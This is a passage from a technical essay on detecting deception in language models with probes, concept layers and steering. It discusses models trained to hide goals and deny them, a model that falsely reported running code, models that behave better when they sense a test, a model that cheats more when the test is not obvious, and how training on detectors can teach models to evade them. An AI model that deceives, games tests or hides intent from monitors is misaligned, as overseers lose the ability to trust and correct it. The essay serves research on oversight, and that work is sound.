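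The probes also worked on false statements that Chinese models make about politically sensitive subjects, with AUCs of at least 98% for all but the smallest model. This test left out every answer that a judge found neither clearly true nor clearly false, so it was easier than real use. Hollinsworth and colleagues don't try to detect statements that are true but misleading. When *AgentDecept* widened its target from false statements to concealment and equivocation, detection at a 2% false alarm rate fell from 56.8% to 35.9%.

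### Models with planted goals

The hardest test of these probes used eight versions of Qwen 3.6 27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. One, for example, invents citations when asked about AI safety. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model about its own goal and about goals it did not have. A model's false denial of its own goal can match its true denial of another goal word for word, so only its internal state can show which one is the lie.

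The AUC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of the models, 81% and 83% for two more, and 63% for a model trained to underperform at maths. The team argues that this last model may not believe it has the goal, because the AUC rose to 93% once the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. Another possible explanation is that the example makes the model's denial contradict the conversation itself, and the training data consisted of that kind of lie.

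How well the probe detected the eighth model's lies depended on the type of user. When the system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer, the model steers questions about computer chips towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider. With free users it behaves normally. When an enterprise customer asks about this goal, the model falsely denies it, and the probe flagged 94% of these denials with 2% false alarms. When a free user asks, the model gives the same denial, but the probe flagged only 2% of these denials with 2% false alarms, which is no better than chance.

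Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different persona with free users, and that this persona might be said to believe its denial. In that case the probe correctly detects no lie. But the auditor wanted to know whether the model has a hidden goal, and it does. If the auditor initially puts the probability of a hidden goal at 20%, a low reading reduces it to 1.5% when the auditor poses as an enterprise customer, but leaves it at 20% when the auditor poses as a free user.

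Two details make the overall result less impressive. The test included only lies that another monitor had recognised from the model's written reasoning, so it excluded lies that left no trace there. A much simpler method, comparing how likely the model was to admit or deny having lied, also worked about as well, with a median AUC of 91.3% over the eight models against 90.8% for the probe.

Earlier results with planted goals were worse. Cooney and colleagues, who built seven of the eight models, found probes ineffective on them, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools for reading internal states did not help an AI agent that audits other models. More varied training data and more flexible probes seem to have solved much of the problem for direct denials, but they don't help an auditor who doesn't know which goal to ask about.

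### Readings in Anthropic's assessments

Anthropic uses internal readings mainly to investigate behaviour that already looks suspicious. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a network that turns the hidden state at a token into a plain-language description. A Claude-based investigator then looks for places where these descriptions differ from what the model wrote.

In one coding session, the model had no way to run code but reported that its second version had won decisively "in my runs". The descriptions at those tokens included a statement that the model "never actually ran it". In a long simulated conversation with an emotionally dependent user, the descriptions referred to a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading. The coding case is more convincing because the missing tool independently proves that the model made up the result. Anthropic likewise reports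 that internal readings from Mythos 5, the previously released model, indicate awareness that some reckless actions were transgressive.

An auditor can't determine from this how much to trust a low reading. Anthropic applied the method to transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, mostly from an early version of the model. That is a sensible way to find out why a model misbehaved, but it can't show how many deceptive transcripts would have had innocent descriptions.

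### Suppressing the awareness of being tested

Anthropic also edits a concept to check its own tests. A model that realises it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. So researchers find directions for evaluation awareness, subtract them from the hidden states and run the tests again. If behaviour gets worse, the original tests may have overestimated how well the model behaves in real use.

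Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but the rate rose to about 8% after such an edit. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes a finding of "modest increases" in certain kinds of behaviour for the model of that name, whose system card Anthropic published in February 2026. In April, suppression made Claude Mythos Preview cooperate more with misuse and harmful system prompts, but it had little effect on deception or power-seeking, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that model's card. Later that month, Claude Opus 4.7 became more deceptive under suppression than earlier models had, which Anthropic called moderately concerning.

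These edits raise the same problem as honesty steering, because the direction may encode more than the named concept. Test prompts often involve strange or manipulative users, so a direction that separates test prompts from ordinary ones could also encode suspicion of the user. Removing that suspicion would make a model more likely to help with harmful requests, whether or not it had detected a test. The results for Mythos Preview fit this explanation well, since misuse increased and deception barely changed.

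*Evaluation Awareness* also describes a plot of six steering conditions in which misbehaviour generally increased with evaluation awareness. If the edits exposed bad behaviour by removing awareness, the conditions with the least awareness should have had the most misbehaviour. Six points are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that the edits also changed something else. Besides a random direction, a good control would be a direction for distrust unrelated to tests.

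Hua et al. (2026) ran a test with a known answer in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*. They trained a model to write Python type hints, which are notes on what kind of data a variable holds, more often in evaluations than in deployment. They took their steering vector from the model before this training, so it could not have been fitted to the planted habit. Suppressing evaluation awareness made the model behave in evaluations as it did in deployment. Suspicion of the user is unlikely to explain a change in coding style, so this is good evidence that the method can work. It doesn't show that every rise in misbehaviour after such an edit reflects how the model would act in deployment.

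The question has become more pressing since the release of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of this model's audit transcripts, internal readings linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic says that the model's suspicion of being tested makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict. But cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction.

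A quick outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the public version of the same model a task that it could solve by cheating. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The line could also have reminded the model to behave well. Still, the result suggests that good behaviour in a test can depend on how obvious the test is, so a reliable way to remove a model's awareness of being tested would be useful.

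### Tracing a harmful output to its concepts

A concept layer should make auditing easier because its concepts have names. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (March 2026) describes a two-stage procedure for Steerling-8B. First, an auditor starts from a harmful output, identifies the concepts that contributed to it, and searches 11 billion chunks of training text for passages with a similar meaning. The auditor then either suppresses those concepts or copies in the concept readings from a preferred response, such as "I cannot help with that".

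In the worked example, the model was asked which household materials could make an explosive device, and it listed items such as clothespins and nitrile gloves. When the readings from the refusal were copied in, it answered "I can not help with that." This shows that overwriting the readings can control the output, but not that the audit had found the cause of the harmful answer, because the copied readings would have replaced any answer, whatever had produced it.

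The example also suggests that the readings contain more detail than broad topics. The model repeated the copied sentence almost exactly, and a concept called "refusal" would not specify those words. The wording may have come through the unknown concepts, or through known ones that encode more than their names indicate.

Guide Labs also tested prompts about weapons, self-harm and manipulation. Without retraining, suppression and copying together reduced the share of harmful responses from 80% to 29%, a better result than fine-tuning a Llama 8B base model on 10,000 corrective examples. But a model that refused every question would score 0%, and Guide Labs doesn't report how often the edited model refused harmless requests. It also doesn't compare the chosen concepts with random ones, a comparison that mattered a great deal when Basu and colleagues edited the same model.

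The search through the training text has a similar gap, because its similarity score measures how close two texts are in meaning, not whether one caused the other. Advice about smoke bombs matched a guide to making them at home. The guide is a plausible source, but the model could have learned the same advice from hundreds of other pages. To show that a passage caused an output, Guide Labs would need to train a model without that passage, or at least estimate what removing it would change.

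A more informative test would suppress only the concepts the audit identified and compare the result with suppressing other, equally active concepts. If the audit found the cause, suppressing the identified concepts should reduce harmful answers much more than suppressing the others, and answers to harmless questions should stay the same.

### Training a model on its own readings

The forum post about Steerling-8B raises the more basic objection that the model's concept loss is an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the signals that people use to inspect it. Such training rewards readings that look right, but the model's decisions can still depend on computations that the readings don't capture. If that happens, the readings are no longer independent evidence about those decisions.

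How serious this is depends on what the training rewards. Steerling's concept loss rewards agreement with the labels, so it does not encourage the model to hide deception that the labels record. Training that penalised every high "deception" reading would be much riskier, because the model could avoid the penalty either by lying less or by representing its lies some other way.

Results from two related methods, neither involving a concept layer, suggest that both outcomes are possible. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) cites a finding by Baker and colleagues that training on a model's written reasoning may not prevent misbehaviour and may teach the model to hide its intent. A 2025 paper by Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave reports that preference learning with lie detectors "can induce honesty or evasion".

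Guide Labs has not answered the forum post directly. Its closest reply is the statement in *Alignment Without Retraining* that every generation flows through concept representations, which people can edit. Such edits show that overwriting the readings changes the output, but an auditor needs to know whether the unedited readings account for the model's decisions.

In the most relevant experiment, Sun and colleagues removed the adversarial training from CB-LLM. The concept readings stayed just as accurate, but edits failed much more often. So training on concept labels can produce accurate readings that have little effect on the output, as the objection predicts, and an additional training loss can do much to prevent this. The experiment covers only topics, though, and hiding those would give a model no advantage.

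To test how well a concept layer represents deception, researchers could plant a hidden goal in a model that has one and ask the model about the goal, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did with ordinary models. They could then compare the layer's "deception" reading with the output of a probe that wasn't used to train the model. If the probe detected lies that the reading missed, the hidden state would contain signs of deception that the named concept did not represent.

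## Which findings from image classifiers carry over to language models

Leakage in image classifiers comes from graded concept values, incomplete concept sets and training that rewards any useful signal. None of these is specific to images, so a language model with named concepts should leak too. The amount of harm is harder to predict, because people edit language models for different reasons, with poorer labels and at a different point in the computation. Some evidence comes from models that share features of both, such as text classifiers with a layer of named concepts.

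### Writing in a value that is false

In the bird experiments, a correction replaces a wrong reading with the right one, but safety researchers often do the opposite. When they suppress a model's awareness of being tested, they usually replace a true reading with a false one, because the model has correctly detected the test.

A hidden copy of the concept matters much more when an edit sets the concept to a false value. Suppose an output head refuses when the "harmful" reading plus a copy of it in the unnamed part exceeds 0.8, and both are 0.9 for a question about weapons. Setting the reading to its true value of 1 gives a total of 1.9, and the model still refuses, as it should. Setting the reading to 0 leaves 0.9 from the copy, so the model still refuses and the edit fails. An experiment that only set readings to their true values would not reveal the copy, because the copy agrees with those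 values.

Training on true values doesn't prepare a model for false ones either. Under the endpoint loss, the output head receives the true concepts and the residual from the same input, so training never pairs "no deception" with the residual from a deceptive text. A false value is also more likely to create the unfamiliar combinations that Verghese and colleagues warn about, because the rest of the hidden state still describes the real input.

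Whether an edited concept value is false depends on what the concept describes. A "deception" concept may describe the model's input, such as an email from a fraudster, or the reply the model is about to write. Setting the concept to zero makes the model misinterpret the email if it describes the input, but if it describes the reply, the edit is more like giving the model a goal, and the value becomes true if the edit works. The CB-LLM chatbot has separate neurons for requests and replies, but a direction found in an ordinary model may mix the two.

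Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, tested a related edit on text models, including classifiers for toxicity and emotion. They removed the concepts that most supported a prediction, whether or not those concepts were present, and compared the effect with removing the same number of random ones. When a Qwen model had to fill in a missing verb, removing the chosen concepts had a much stronger effect. This shows that the model relied on those concepts, but not that their names describe them fully. A leaky concept contributes more to the output, so this test is more likely to select it.

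### Judging open-ended text

A species prediction is either right or wrong, so researchers can measure even slight damage from a correction. Deciding whether a reply is honest or helpful takes a judge, usually another language model. If the judge is wrong about a share $e$ of all replies, with or without the edit, a true change of $\Delta$ in the share of good replies appears as

$$\Delta_{\text{judged}} = (1 - 2e)\,\Delta$$

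With an error rate of 20%, a fall of 5 percentage points looks like a fall of 3. If roughly half of the replies are good, researchers would then need about 2.8 times as many replies to detect it.

Scoring more replies doesn't help if the judge's errors depend on the edit. A judge that treats every admission of a mistake as honest will overrate a direction that mixes honesty with a tendency to confess. This makes the side effects of leakage easier to miss, though the leakage itself is no worse. Text classifiers mostly avoid the problem because they predict something with a known answer, such as a reviewer's star rating. Researchers who edit language models can avoid it too by starting with questions whose answers they can check.

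### Concept labels from another model

People labelled the bird photographs, but labelling the text that language models learn from would take them far too long. Even asking a language model to do it can be too slow. Sun and colleagues calculated that labelling 476 concepts in 560,000 encyclopedia entries would take over 266 million queries. They instead used a sentence embedding model, which turns each text and each concept into a vector, and scored how similar the vectors were. This took about 1.6 hours, but a text can score high for a concept that doesn't apply to it. For example, a review that calls a restaurant "not at all overpriced" may still resemble the concept "overpriced".

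Labelling long texts in pieces adds another source of error. In *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models*, Narain, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) had a language model read hospital notes in chunks, and counted a concept as present if the model said yes for any chunk. If the model wrongly said yes for 2% of chunks, a patient with ten chunks of notes would get a false label 18% of the time.

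Narain and colleagues built a model to detect acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe lung condition, from the records of 1,953 patients. Adding concepts from doctors' notes to those from laboratory values raised performance by 8–10%, and correcting wrong concepts fixed some misclassified cases. They argue that the new concepts leak less because doctors wrote the notes independently of the labels. This is doubtful, because the clinician who labelled the patients had read the same notes. Also, one of the new concepts is the language model's overall impression of whether the patient had ARDS, which is nearly the same as the label.

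Another experiment with text shows that correcting a model's concept values can fix its prediction even when one of the new values is wrong. *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) describes a restaurant review in which the classifier had misread two concepts, "waiting time" and "waiting area". When ChatGPT supplied the concept values, the predicted rating became correct, even though ChatGPT had also got a concept wrong. A person then fixed that error. In the same study, ChatGPT's labels for the quality of acting in film reviews were right 73% of the time.

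Studies of image classifiers confirm that correcting concepts helps less when the labels are wrong. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared six ways of choosing which bird and animal concepts to correct. With all six, corrections helped less as the labels got noisier, and noisier labels lowered accuracy even after every concept had been corrected. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) flipped 10–40% of the training labels at random. Corrections then helped ordinary models much less, but the drop was smaller for models trained with a loss based on preferences between labels.

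Random labelling errors are probably less harmful than a labelling model's systematic errors. If 20% of labels flip at random, texts with the concept still get the right label 80% of the time, and a classifier can learn the boundary. If a labelling model always misses subtle deception, the classifier can't learn that boundary from its labels, and using the same model to correct the reading would repeat the mistake.

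Even good labels wouldn't rule out leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because this helps it predict "male". To detect such leakage, the paper orders concepts from least to most correlated with the answer. It trains one classifier on the true values of the first few concepts and another on the model's values for the same concepts. If the second classifier does much better, the concepts are leaking. The method needs true labels only for a test set, so it could work for language models if people labelled a few thousand passages.

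### A model that rereads its own text

An image classifier computes its concepts once per image, while a language model recomputes them for every token, partly from the text it has already written. Editing the hidden state doesn't change that text, so the text acts like a residual channel. For example, if the model has already falsely claimed that it never opened a file, the claim stays in the text, and the next hidden state can represent deception again even if someone has just set the deception concept to zero.

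Small effects can also add up over a long reply. Suppose an edit raised the loss by 0.0054 at each token of a good 500-token reply, as much as the worst partial corrections did on the bird images with the endpoint loss alone. The total rise would be 2.7, making that reply about 15 times less likely. Much of this drop could be harmless because most questions have many good replies, but one wrong token in a calculation or computer command can spoil the result.

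On the other hand, rereading lets a model correct an odd sentence in the next one, so it is unclear whether leakage does more or less damage in long texts. The tests of Steerling-8B and CB-LLM kept the edit in place throughout, so they don't show whether a concept returns once the edit stops. Researchers could find out by editing a concept for only the first 50 tokens and comparing the concept's later readings with those from an unedited run.

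### Missing concepts and unfamiliar inputs

Concept sets for general language are much less complete than those for birds, which should make leakage worse. In bird classification, Verghese and colleagues found that full corrections and the worst partial corrections both did more harm when the concepts explained less about the species.

But a model with a large unnamed channel also has less need to encode extra information in its named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga trained a bird classifier with 22 named concepts, 500 unlabelled numbers and the endpoint loss. It was 73.3% accurate, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model with the same concepts.

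He then listed the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, almost as many as the 4.5 shared by two independent models trained from different random starting points. Without the endpoint loss, the overlap was only 2.0. A model can therefore get missing information from an unnamed channel and still use its named concepts much as a leak-free model does. Steerling's teacher forcing resembles the endpoint loss but stops before training ends, so the finished model may not use its named concepts this way.

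The unnamed channel can make concept corrections less effective on unfamiliar inputs. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) added specks of noise to test photographs and then corrected the concepts. In ordinary concept bottleneck models, a correction writes in a fixed value, so correcting every concept gave the same accuracy with or without noise. Concept embedding models remained much less accurate on the noisy photographs even after every concept was corrected, because the vectors that a correction selects still depend on the noisy image. The researchers call this leakage poisoning.

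In their alternative, MixCEM, each of a concept's two vectors combines a fixed part $\bar{c}_i$ with a part $r_i(x)$ that depends on the image:

$$c_i = \bar{c}_i + \big(1 - H(\hat{p}_i)\big)\, r_i(x)$$

The term $H(\hat{p}_i)$ is the entropy of the concept's predicted probability, so the second part shrinks when the prediction is uncertain. On noisy animal photographs with only a tenth of the concepts, MixCEM's accuracy after corrections was up to about 48% higher than that of a concept embedding model. MixCEM did not always recover the accuracy it had on clean photographs, and it did less well on two datasets with unreliable concept labels.

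Language models may well have the same problem, since Steerling's residual and most of an ordinary model's hidden state also stay in place after an edit. Safety researchers often work with unusual inputs, such as prompts designed to get around a model's training.

MixCEM's solution would need changes, however, because it relies on concept readings becoming uncertain on unfamiliar inputs. In a model with tens of thousands of concepts, nearly all readings are close to zero for any text. A "deception" reading of 0.02 has an entropy of only 0.14 bits, so MixCEM would keep 86% of the input-dependent part even if the model had missed a new kind of lie.

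### Passing on words instead of numbers

Another way to limit leakage is to give the last stage of a model only the names of the concepts. *Chat-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) estimates concepts from an image and passes the names of those with a value above 0.5 to a language model, which picks the answer from a list of candidates. Users can correct it in conversation, for example by saying that a bird's bill is orange-red, or mention a feature outside the concept set.

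On images of white blood cells, an ordinary concept bottleneck model was 98.8% accurate, but correcting its concepts did not improve its accuracy. Chat-CBM was 98.6% accurate and did improve when its concepts were corrected. He et al. attribute the difference to leakage in the ordinary model. Parisini et al. offer a way to check this. They train a new output head on the true concepts and measure how much more accurate it is than the original model with all its concepts corrected. If the two are equally accurate, the concepts may simply lack information, or the head may be too simple.

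Chat-CBM still relies partly on the graded concept values. An ordinary classifier uses them to choose the list of candidates, and for the birds it narrowed 200 species to two before the language model saw any names. On datasets without concept labels, another language model that knew the right answer chose the corrections, so the gains there don't show how much a person without the answer could improve the model.

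In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) classify an image from a written caption alone and describe their design as leakage-free by construction. The caption can still include clues unrelated to the object being classified, such as a garden feeder behind a bird, but people can read everything that reaches the classifier.

Information can also move from a concept's value to its weight. In *Self-supervised Interpretable Concept-based Models for Text Classification* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2024), the language model Mixtral labels which concepts are present in a text. Mixtral is not trained on the task, so the task cannot alter the concept values. But each concept's weight depends on a learned vector for that text. "Good food" could therefore be true in two restaurant reviews but count towards a high rating in one and against it in the other.

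Using only names is much harder when a model has to generate text. As He and colleagues acknowledge, their design loses information when concepts are missing. In next-word prediction, many concepts are always missing. In the missing-verb test by Ranjbar and colleagues, the Qwen model ranked possible words less well when it had to use concepts than when it did not, even though the task was much simpler than writing freely.

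### Edits that come late

A concept bottleneck model chooses the species after computing the concepts, but a language model with a concept layer at the end may make much of its decision before that layer. Suppose a model covers up a mistake by giving a false date, 1997. By the last layer, the hidden state already makes "1997" the likely next token. Turning down "deception" in the concept layer lowers the scores of words linked to deception but may not affect the date.

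Bidusa and Markovitch (2025), in *Concept Layers*, inserted the layer earlier, before the last of the six layers of a small text model. Their matrix $M$ has one row for each of 100 concepts. Multiplying the hidden state $h$ by $M$ gives the concept scores, and the pseudo-inverse $M^{\dagger}$ turns these scores back into a hidden state:

$$h' = M^{\dagger} M h$$

With no residual, only 100 of the 384 dimensions get through. After brief further training, the model's accuracy on three classification tasks stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the original.

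This does not show that the concepts are meaningful, because $M^{\dagger}M$ depends only on the space the concept vectors span. 100 other concepts spanning the same space would give the same $h'$. Tapli and colleagues found a similar weakness in image classifiers with irrelevant concepts.

The design does make edits at that layer more selective. If the concept vectors are linearly independent, changing the "politics" score and converting the scores back leaves the other 99 scores unchanged. In ordinary steering, adding the "politics" vector would also raise the "law" score if the two vectors pointed in similar directions. Bidusa and Markovitch suggest using such edits to keep politics from influencing a credit decision, but offer only a proof of concept.

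An early edit can change more of the model's computation, but later layers may rebuild the concept from other information. A late edit has a more predictable immediate effect, but may come too late to change the decision. It is unclear whether leakage is less of a problem for early or late edits. Ranjbar and colleagues' design takes concepts from several layers, but it doesn't answer this question because all the concepts go straight to the output head, and editing one does not affect the layers in between.

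### Which findings carry over

| Finding from image classifiers | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate concept can carry extra information | Carries over | Graded values, missing concepts and joint training cause this, and language models with a concept layer can have all three |
| A large unnamed channel can make edits ineffective | Carries over | Edits to CB-LLM failed more often without a loss that removed topics from its unnamed neurons |
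| A better answer after an edit does not prove that the concept is pure | Carries over | An edit can improve the answer through extra information in the concept, whatever the type of model |
| Missing concepts increase leakage and harm | Carries over with changes | Concept sets for language are less complete, but a large residual may hold information that would otherwise leak into named concepts |
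| Noisy labels make corrections less useful | Carries over with changes | Labelling models make systematic errors, which can become part of what a concept means to the model |
| Hard values and independent training limit leakage | Carries over with changes | Concept names can be enough to choose a label, but generating text takes much more information |
| Training on true concept values makes corrections more useful | Carries over with changes | Steering often writes in false values, which this training does not cover |
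| Setting concepts to their true values can make the output worse | Untested | Edits to Steerling-8B and CB-LLM used chosen values, not true ones that someone had checked |
| Correcting some concepts can do harm even when correcting all of them helps | Untested | Most edits to language models are partial, but a test would need true values for many concepts at once |
| Leaked information can survive a correction and mislead the model on unfamiliar inputs | Untested | A language model's residual also survives edits, but the experiments used only images |
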